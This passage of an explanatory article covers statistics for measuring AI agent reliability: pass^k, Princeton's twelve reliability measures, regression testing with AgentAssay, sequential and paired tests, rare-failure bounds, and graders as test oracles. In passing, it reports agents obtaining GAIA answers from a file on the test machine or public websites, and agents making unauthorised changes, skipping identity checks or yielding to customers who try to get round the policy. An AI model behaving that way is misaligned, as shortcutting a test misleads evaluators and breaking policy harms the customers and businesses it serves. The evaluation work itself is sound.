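| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

In five trials, Devstral-2 would be expected to succeed every time on 49% of tasks, fail every time on 24%, and have mixed results on 27%. Its pass^5 is almost five times what it would be if every task were equally uncertain, so it is much closer to the agent with fixed strengths than to the one that is equally uncertain on every task. DeepSWE-preview has mixed results on 37% of tasks. Retrying helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where five attempts solved 24.9 percentage points more tasks than one attempt. The same model was therefore fairly steady in one agent program and much less so in another, which is a reason to measure the whole agent and not just the model inside it.

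The exact percentages may not apply to other agents, because all the tasks are in programming and the three models, all from 2025, are weaker than the best current ones.

### Scores in 2026

Average success on customer-service tasks has risen a lot since 2024. In March 2026, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed a best average of 83.1% on the 26 airline tasks that remained after those with known faults were removed. GPT-4o had scored 35.2% on the original 50, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the removed tasks were impossible to pass. Consistency still trails average success. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 81.6% on one trial of the τ²-bench retail tasks, but its pass^4 was 56.1%.

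Models with similar averages can differ in consistency. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a pass@1 of 0.68 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 0.67, but Claude leads on pass^3, with 0.58 to GPT-5.2's 0.53.

Scores are much lower on harder work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts at the end of a month, and ran each task eight times. A trial passed only if it met every criterion set by the accountants who wrote the task, an average of almost 14 per task. No model had a pass@8 above 21.5% or a pass^8 above 2.6%. Muse-Spark-1.1 had the highest pass@8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest pass^8, and Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 had the highest main score, which gives partial credit, at 56.4%.

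The pass^8 ranking deserves little weight, because 2.6% of 160 is about four tasks. When k equals the number of trials, one unlucky failure removes a task from the total. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) similarly warns that pass@k rankings become unstable as k approaches the number of trials.

Grading errors also accumulate over repeated trials. The language model that graded the accounting tasks agreed with human experts on 97.1% of criteria, but it rejected 2.6% of the criteria that the experts said an agent had met. Eight trials of a task with ten criteria require 80 judgements. If the errors were independent, a flawless agent would have only about a one in eight chance of passing all 80. The errors probably cluster on particular criteria, which would reduce the effect, but a very low pass^8 may still partly reflect grading errors.

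### Twelve measures instead of one

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that success rates leave out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They drew up 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, in four groups.

| Group | Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², with p the success rate over repeated trials of a task |
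| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between trials |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between trials |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and similar quantities between trials |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with artificial tool failures, divided by the normal rate |
| | Environment | Success rate after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by the normal rate |
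| | Wording | Success rate with paraphrased instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
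| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

They applied these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were the 26 corrected airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions that require browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, they used five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or renamed and reformatted what the tools returned.

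The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that publishes the scores, also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on how the team combined the scores. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and it ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest. Robustness is above 0.8 for every agent, so it has little room to rise, which limits how much the average can change. Predictability varies more, from 0.43 to 0.84. Reliability and accuracy also have no common scale, so a gain of 0.1 in one can't be compared directly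 with a gain of 10 points in the other. The results for individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

Surprisingly, many agents handled rephrased requests worse than broken tools. Most scored 0.95 or more out of 1 with broken tools, but scores for rephrased requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scored 0.76 lost about a quarter of its successes when requests were rephrased. Chance may account for some of the loss, because the researchers cap each score at 1, so a lucky run with rephrased requests can't offset an unlucky one. But they cap the scores for broken tools in the same way, and those stay close to 1. A refund agent could therefore succeed in eight trials with identical wording but fail when a customer writes "I want my money back" instead of "please refund my order".

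The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action across trials but in a different order, which matters for a rule such as verifying a customer before paying. Newer models were better at stating how confident they should be on average, but they were not consistently better at telling which tasks they had completed and which they had failed, and on GAIA some recent models were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

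Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever a model allowed it, and they suggest that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures. The programming study gives some reason to doubt that, since its scores varied no less at temperature 0. Rabanser and colleagues' study is more clearly limited by its use of only two benchmarks (one with 26 tasks), a single agent program for each, and a language model to judge safety. The team also found that agents could get some of GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from public websites, and it blocked access to these sources before producing the final results.

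### Consistent failure

Unlike pass^k, the score for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. Both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

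The Princeton team deliberately gives full marks for consistency to an agent that always fails, because it wanted to separate consistency from ability. On the team's website, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of trials and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The most accurate succeeds in 80.0% and scores only slightly higher, at 0.85. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%. Someone who compared only consistency scores might therefore choose the least accurate agent over one that succeeds in about half of its trials.

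The score doesn't show whether the failures resemble each other. A refund agent that overpays in one trial, refuses in the next and refunds the wrong customer in the third has failed all three, so its score is 1. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems audit medical reasoning, compares the answers themselves. It splits agreement between trials into pass^k and the share of cases in which every trial gave the same wrong answer. A repeated wrong answer suggests a mistaken belief or a gap in the instructions, which a developer may be able to correct.

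Five trials are also too few to estimate (2p − 1)² well. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly between successes and failures, so its score would average 0.2. This is the same upward bias as in (c/n)^k. The Princeton team says it chose to describe the trials it observed rather than infer the results of further trials. An earlier version of its formula had a worse error. It gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Outside readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it before final publication.

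### What pass^k leaves out

There is no natural value for k. An agent that succeeds in 99% of trials has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%, and one that succeeds in 1% has a pass@100 of 63%. The choice of k can make almost any agent look hopeless or excellent. The benchmarks above use k values of 3, 4, 5 and 8, so their scores can't be compared directly even where the tasks are similar. Publishing the number of successes on each task would solve this, because readers could calculate either measure for any k up to the number of trials.

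Pass^k also combines ability with consistency. A pass^4 of 0.5 could come from an agent that completes the same half of its tasks every time, or from one that completes each task 84% of the time. Reporting pass@1 as well distinguishes them, because it would be 50% for the first agent and 84% for the second.

Both estimators assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success, which isn't true if leftover files or an overloaded server spoil several trials at once. A more basic mistake is to count the wrong thing as a trial. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that used the number of unit tests in the formula instead of the number of attempts. Two made-up agents each submitted a single, incorrect program. One program passed four of ten tests and the other passed two of five, and the tool gave the agents pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000.

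Neither measure reflects how bad a failure is. Refunding $55 for a $40 kettle and forgetting to mention a delivery date each count as one failed trial. Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtracting the result from 1. They keep this safety score out of the overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of trials gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A shop that wants to rule out the catastrophe would need to count severe violations directly. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

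### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. They accept that a perfect agent would not need the separate measurement, since its pass^k would be 100% for every k and its consistency would be perfect. Making agents more capable would then be enough. Until then, one of two equally accurate agents may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a team can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

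The team's figures give the objection some support. The four most accurate agents on the Princeton website are also the four most reliable overall. This overlap is partly arithmetic, since (2p − 1)² has to approach 1 as p does, but it suggests that a buyer who knew only the accuracy scores would probably still pick one of the more reliable agents. The order within the group differs, though, as the most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and the most accurate, at 80.0%, ranks third for reliability.

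The objection is also weaker than it sounds because repeated success requires a very high success rate on each trial. To reach a pass^8 of 90% on a task, an agent has to succeed in 98.7% of trials. The best average on the corrected airline tasks in March was 83%. An agent with that average falls far short of 98.7% on many tasks unless its failures are confined to a few, and only repeated trials can show whether they are.

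## How many trials does it take to show that an agent got worse?

When a team rewrites an agent's instructions or moves the agent to a new model, it needs to check whether the agent still does what it used to do. For ordinary code, running an assertion such as f(x) = y once is enough. For an agent, the team has to replace that assertion with the claim that f(x) is acceptable with probability at least θ, a threshold the team chooses.

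A limited number of trials may not settle that claim either way. AgentAssay, an open-source testing tool (Bhardwaj, 2026), therefore has three verdicts instead of the usual two. It calculates the range of success rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the threshold θ and fails if the whole range is below it. If θ lies inside the range, the verdict is inconclusive, and the team has to run more trials or leave the decision to a person.

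### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

Suppose the refund agent completes a task in 18 of 20 trials. The best guess at its success rate is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse agent could easily have produced the same result. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one after n trials. With z = 1.96, the interval contains the true rate in about 95% of evaluations. Solving for p gives the two limits:

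[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 successes in 20 trials, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval are about 0.70 and 0.97. A common shortcut calculates the standard error using the observed success rate p̂ in place of the true rate p. It gives limits of 0.77 and 1.03, but a success rate can't exceed 1.

If the threshold is 85%, this result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj works through larger samples with the same observed rate of 90%. The verdict is still inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials, and the lower limit reaches 85% only at 200. Even then, one success fewer than the observed 180 would leave the verdict inconclusive. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would get fewer than 180 successes in almost half of all 200-trial evaluations, so a team should set the threshold well below the rate it expects or accept that many verdicts will be inconclusive.

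### The price of catching a fall

A test for regressions can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real fall. Its power is the probability that it detects a fall of a given size. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of trials, and the team wants a 90% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it already knows the old rate exactly, it needs

n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 100 trials.

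The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. More often the team has to measure the old version as well, and then both measurements contain noise:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 trials of each version.

Halving the size of the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745 trials of each version. Bhardwaj puts the cost of one run of a complex agent at $5 to $15, so 100 trials of each of 50 tasks would cost between $25,000 and $75,000 every time the team checked a change. Assuming the typical spread they saw between runs on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes nine complete runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

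AgentAssay reports a regression only if the observed fall is also at least as large as the fall the team wants to detect. This condition aims to ignore differences too small to matter, but it also weakens the test. If the team wants to detect a 10-point fall and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time, so the tool will miss about half of these regressions however many trials the team runs. Bhardwaj's proof puts the detection rate at 90% or more, which can't be right. A team that wants to catch a 10-point fall should set the cut-off for the observed fall lower, for example at 5 points.

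### Stopping early

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes money when the answer is obvious early on. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, instead compares how well two hypotheses explain the results after each trial. In this example, the hypotheses are that the agent's success rate is still 90% and that it has dropped to 80%. A success is slightly less likely at the lower rate (0.8/0.9), while a failure is twice as likely (0.2/0.1). The test keeps a running sum of the logarithms of these ratios, so each success subtracts 0.118 from the score and each failure adds 0.693. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, trials continue until the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and the agent passes, or rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and it fails.

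Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes. The test takes about 54 trials on average if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of the 100 that a fixed-size test needs. It takes longest, about 80 trials on average, when the true rate is near 85%, because successes and failures then roughly cancel. Bhardwaj's worked example has different figures (52 trials at 90%, 34 at 80%, and 109 for a fixed-size test), but the formulas printed with it give 54, 54 and 190. The test assumes that the team already knows the old version's success rate.

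A team can't get the same saving by watching an ordinary confidence interval and stopping as soon as it clears the threshold. Every look is another chance for a lucky or unlucky streak to produce the wrong verdict. Wald's boundaries already allow for a check after every trial. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can become invalid when evaluators use them this way, and it offers tests that keep false alarms within a set limit no matter when the evaluator stops.

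*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops repeating a question once its estimate of the score is precise or stable enough. In nine evaluations of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping early can miss rare events, and a single success at a dangerous task may matter, so the tool runs more trials before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This safeguard wouldn't apply to a refund agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time, because the rare event there is a failure. The team would have to reverse the scoring, so that an overpayment counts as 1 and a correct refund as 0.

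### Comparing the same tasks

Tasks that are hard for the old version are usually hard for the new one. If each version attempts a different set, one may do better only because its tasks were easier. A paired comparison gives both versions the same tasks and analyses the difference on each. For average scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more the versions agree on which tasks are hard, the less uncertain the difference between them. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the scores of different leading models on individual questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Two versions of one agent are probably even more alike.

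For tasks with one pass-or-fail result per version, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two versions' results differ. For example, the old version might pass 160 of 200 tasks and the new one 148, with 22 tasks going from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 32 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this bad for the new version would occur about 2.5% of the time. Someone who compared 160 with 148 as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks would get about 8% and might dismiss the drop as chance.

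Pairing works best with repeated trials, because the two reduce different kinds of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to each question. On the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, two models that each solve about half typically need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Adding more answers per question eventually stops helping much. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an idealised example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only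 to 6.6.

Repeated trials can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten trials of each of 20 tasks aren't 200 independent results. If an agent always passes 15 of the tasks and always fails the other five, it scores 75%, and the usual formula for 200 independent trials gives a standard error of 3.1 points. But the repeats added no information, since one trial per task would have shown the same thing. As evidence about other tasks of the same kind, the result is only as good as 20 independent trials, with a standard error of 9.7 points. Clustered standard errors make this correction by adding a term for results that vary together:

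SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different trials of the same task, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts every such pair twice. The same formula works for similar tasks, such as ten requests about the same order. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

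A team needs the larger error if it wants to predict how the agent will treat other customers, because the choice of tasks is then the main source of uncertainty. The results on those 20 tasks never vary, so a team that only wants to know how the agent does on them can ignore the larger error.

### Why the suite is almost never green

In continuous integration, one failing test blocks a release. Suppose a suite has 100 independent tests, each of which the agent passes 99% of the time. The suite passes with probability 0.99^100 = 0.37, so the rule would block 63% of releases even if the agent never changed. A pass is also weak evidence that the agent hasn't got worse. If its success rate on one task fell from 99% to 90%, the suite would still pass in 33% of runs, compared with 37% before. For the suite to pass 95% of the time, the agent would have to pass each test 99.95% of the time.

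Replacing every assertion with a statistical test doesn't solve this on its own. If each of 100 tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unchanged agent will fail five on average, and at least one in 99.4% of runs of the suite. Two corrections are common, Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm across the suite. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the regressions it reports. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction to every comparison a team runs, so the team can't run 100 tests and correct only for the three it reports.

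The corrections make each test less sensitive. For 100 tasks, the strictest step of Holm's method allows at most a 0.05% risk of a false alarm on a single task. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on that task would then take about 523 trials of each version instead of 214.

Few teams can afford that for every task, and the tasks don't all need the same threshold. A shop might accept an agent that mentions the delivery date in 85% of cases but insist on 99.9% for checking a customer's identity. AgentAssay allows a separate threshold for each test, but if no test fails and at least one is inconclusive, the whole suite is inconclusive and a person has to decide. With dozens of tests close to their thresholds, that could happen at almost every release.

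An average score can hide serious losses, although testing only the average would take far fewer trials. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. The questions came in three sets, which tested graduate-level knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They counted a question as a regression if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three sets, by 1.9 to 7.3 points, yet between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each set regressed.

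A single trial would not have reliably detected these losses. Xu and Wu found 202 regressions across all the comparisons. When they picked one answer per model at random, only 87 of these changed from right to wrong, as did 88 questions that were not confirmed regressions. The share of regressions may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers chose question sets on which the models' results varied. They also tested single questions rather than agent tasks.

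They also found that some of the damage matters only for some uses. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the grader ignored small differences in format. A program that parses the model's output might break after that update, while a person reading the same output might notice nothing.

A practical compromise is to test the average across tasks for a general decline and reserve many trials for the few tasks where a failure would be serious. The team has to choose those tasks before it sees the results, or it will pick whichever ones happened to fail.

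### AgentAssay's experiments

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), running 7,605 trials for $227 in total. The main result is that Wald's test needed 22 trials where a fixed-size test used 100, or 78% fewer.

We can learn little about detecting regressions from that saving, because every agent in the comparison succeeded in every trial. Wald's test always stops at the same point when every trial succeeds, which is why it took 22 trials every time. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials, and at a 90% success rate the saving would be closer to half. The tasks also seem to have been short. In the first set of experiments, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per trial, far fewer than an agent would use over dozens of steps.

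Bhardwaj's second claim is that what the paper calls behavioural fingerprints can reveal changes that pass-or-fail testing misses. A pass-or-fail result discards most of what happened in a trial, so AgentAssay also summarises each trace as a fingerprint of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what it cost. Hotelling's T², a multivariate version of the t-test, then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing.

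The 0% is unsurprising, since the success rate never changed. The 86% is harder to interpret, because Bhardwaj describes no deliberate change to the agents in this experiment and says that tests with induced regressions are still in preparation. If the compared fingerprints came from the same unchanged agent, 86% would be a false-alarm rate. Many of the comparisons must have reused the same data, because the fixed-size tests alone would have needed 25,000 separate trials, more than three times as many as in the whole study.

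A simple check is to compare two samples from one unchanged agent and count the false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a check in its method. Xu and Wu did something similar by mixing the results from the two models being compared and relabelling them at random 1,000 times. In every comparison, at least 95% of these shuffles produced no false regressions.

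Even a real change in fingerprint may not be a regression, since an agent that takes fewer steps may have become more efficient. Some serious regressions would also leave the fingerprint unchanged. Refunding $55 involves the same tools, the same number of steps and almost the same text as refunding $40. Fingerprints could still be a quick way to flag when someone should read the traces, if the false-alarm rate turns out to be low.

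### What recorded traces can show

Bhardwaj reports a saving of up to 100%, because the complete version of AgentAssay ran no new trials and relied on recorded traces, with a reported power of 94%. Recorded traces are useful because they show what an agent did. If one contains a refund larger than the payment, the agent that produced it overpaid. A team that writes a better grader can also apply it to old traces without running the agent again. Traces of the old version can serve as the baseline, so only the new version needs new trials. In the example with 214 trials of each version, this halves the number of new trials.

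Traces recorded from the old version can't show what a changed agent will do. Bhardwaj's theorem says that regression testing needs traces from the new version, which may not exist yet. The 100% saving therefore can't apply to testing whether a new version is worse. AgentAssay can also reduce the number of trials by starting Wald's test with a score carried over from earlier ones, but the test's error limits then hold only if the agent's success rate has hardly changed since those trials, which is what the team is trying to find out.

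If the provider has updated the model or the grader has changed since the team recorded its baseline traces, a difference between the old and new versions may be unrelated to the team's own change. Running some fresh trials of the old version alongside the new one would reveal this.

### Failures too rare to see

If an agent overpays with probability p, the chance that it never overpays in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 300 trials without an overpayment are compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 100 overpayments a month at a shop that handles 10,000 monthly refunds.

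To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 trials without an overpayment, or about 47,000 if it saw one. At $5 a trial, 30,000 trials would cost $150,000. The evidence applies only to the version the shop tested, so strictly speaking the shop would have to start counting again after every change to the model or the instructions.

Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems, such as those in passenger aircraft, that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They argued that combining independently written programs doesn't help, because showing that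 the programs don't fail together would take just as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

A refund agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and its developers can concentrate their trials where failures are most likely. Suppose that one customer in 50 asks for more than they paid and that the agent never overpays anyone else. Then 300 clean trials of such requests would put an upper limit on the failure rate of 1% of those customers, or one in 5,000 of all customers. Trials sampled from all customers would need 15,000 clean results to establish the same limit. The 300 trials are enough only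 if the agent never overpays the other customers, which they don't test. If the shop can't tolerate even that rate, it can program the payment tool to refuse any refund above the payment, and ordinary unit tests can check that code.

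## How can a test decide whether an open-ended answer is right?

Counting an agent's successes requires a way to tell success from failure. Testers call this an oracle, a term William Howden first used in 1978. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* points out that characters in Greek tragedies often misinterpreted the original, mythological oracles.

The refund function has an easy oracle, since any programmer can work out that the answer is $40. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs whose correct answer nobody can work out, and called them non-testable. Some, such as simulations, were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

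Few of an agent's tasks are non-testable in that sense. A shop manager who reads a conversation about a refund can usually tell whether the agent handled it well. But the manager can't read 30,000 conversations, or write down in advance everything a good one might contain.

### Kinds of oracle

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications and sorted oracles by where their information comes from:

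- A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program must do, such as an assertion.
- A derived oracle comes from something else the tester has, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a second program that another team wrote for the same job. Metamorphic relations, which compare related runs without needing the correct output of either, also belong here.
- An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program, because a crash is a fault in almost any program.
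- A human oracle is a person who looks at the result and decides.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. If D(a) means that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) means that a is correct, then soundness is D(a) ⇒ G(a) and completeness is G(a) ⇒ D(a). Neither property is much use alone, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. They say an oracle can't in general be both, so testers have to work with partly correct ones.

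### Four graders for one refund

Suppose the shop wants the agent to verify the kettle customer, refund $40 and explain why it can't refund $55. Each type of grader can confirm part of this.

| Grader | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks the final state | The database contains one refund, for $40 | Whether the agent verified the customer, and what it told them |
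| Code that checks the trace | A successful identity check came before the refund | Whether the explanation was true and easy to follow |
| Language model with a rubric (a list of written criteria) | The agent explained the limit politely | An identity check that the agent claimed to have made but didn't |
| Person | Whether an unforeseen solution, such as a $15 voucher, is acceptable | Details in a long trace, and most of the trials, because reading takes time |

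The check on the final state is usually a derived oracle, because the expected database comes from a reference solution. The check on the trace is a specified oracle. A language model with a rubric is harder to classify. Barr and colleagues describe earlier attempts to derive oracles from ordinary written documents, in which researchers had to restrict English to a small grammar that a computer could translate into logic. A language model can apply the shop's refund policy as written, but its verdict may be wrong and may change if the team repeats the check.

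Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using a language model where necessary, and using people mainly to check the language model. It also suggests grading each criterion separately and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. A person can then grade the trials marked "Unknown", because dropping them would limit the score to trials that were easy to grade.

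Some answers leave no database record for a test to check. For an agent that writes research reports, Anthropic checks whether the sources support each claim, whether the report includes certain key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. These narrower questions are easier to grade consistently than whether the report is good, but a report could pass all three checks and still reach a foolish conclusion.

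Judging test results by hand takes a lot of effort, and software testers have looked for ways to reduce it. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged results faster and more accurately when the inputs were readable words instead of random strings. They also describe tools that cut irrelevant steps from a test before a person sees it. Cutting steps from a long agent trace would probably help the person grading it too, provided that those steps really are irrelevant.

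### Grading the outcome or the path

A team can grade what the agent achieved or the steps it took. The final database would show an overpayment, but not whether the refund agent verified the customer first. It also would not show that the agent had read out another customer's address, since doing so changes no record.

Anthropic usually prefers to grade an agent's result rather than compare its steps with a fixed sequence, because the comparison can fail an agent that acted well. For example, a test might require an agent to look up the order, verify the customer, issue the refund and send a confirmation, in that order. It would then fail an agent that verified the customer before looking up the order, which is arguably safer. Agents also vary the order of their actions between trials, so the test would fail them for harmless variation.

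Most of this conflict disappears if the path check specifies a rule instead of a whole sequence. For the identity rule, every refund at step j must have a successful verification of the same customer at some step i < j. The agent can do everything else in any order. One way to decide whether a step needs such a rule is to ask whether the shop would object to skipping it even if the outcome were right. The shop would object to a missing identity check, but not to a missing second look at the order.

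*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to concentrate on the steps that change the environment. It compared traces from τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified to find where failed trials departed from successful ones. Each additional departure in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on τ-bench's airline tasks and up to 96% on its retail tasks. However, this result is partly due to τ-bench's scoring method, which decides success by comparing databases, because only actions that change the database can make them differ.

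Rabanser and colleagues graded both outcome and path by using τ-bench's database check and having a language model read each full trace for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. On the original 50 airline tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, published by the same university, shows violations in 5% to 41% of tasks, depending on the agent. The database check would also detect some of these, such as wrong charges, but not a missing identity check.

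Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a team see progress, but it can hide a violation. If verification is one of five equally weighted criteria, an agent that never verifies anyone can score 80%. The shop would do better to require every trial to meet the identity rule and give partial credit only for the other criteria.

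### A grader with known error rates

A language model that grades traces sometimes fails a trial that succeeded or passes one that didn't. Its sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it passes a successful trial, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it fails an unsuccessful one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if its sensitivity is 1 and sound if its specificity is 1.

If the agent's true success rate is p, the share of trials that the grader passes is, on average,

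g = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term counts the real successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake. With a true rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the grader reports 0.57 + 0.12 = 69%. A team that knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

p = (g + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 60%.

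Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for graders. The correction assumes that the grader does better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

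With these error rates, the uncorrected score is too high for any agent with a true success rate below 86% and too low for any agent above it, so a perfect agent would score 95%. The grader also shrinks differences between agents, because each extra point of true success adds only 0.65 points to the reported score. A fall from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from 88.5% to 82%. Detecting it with the same risks of error as before would take about 506 trials of each version, compared with 214 with a perfect grader.

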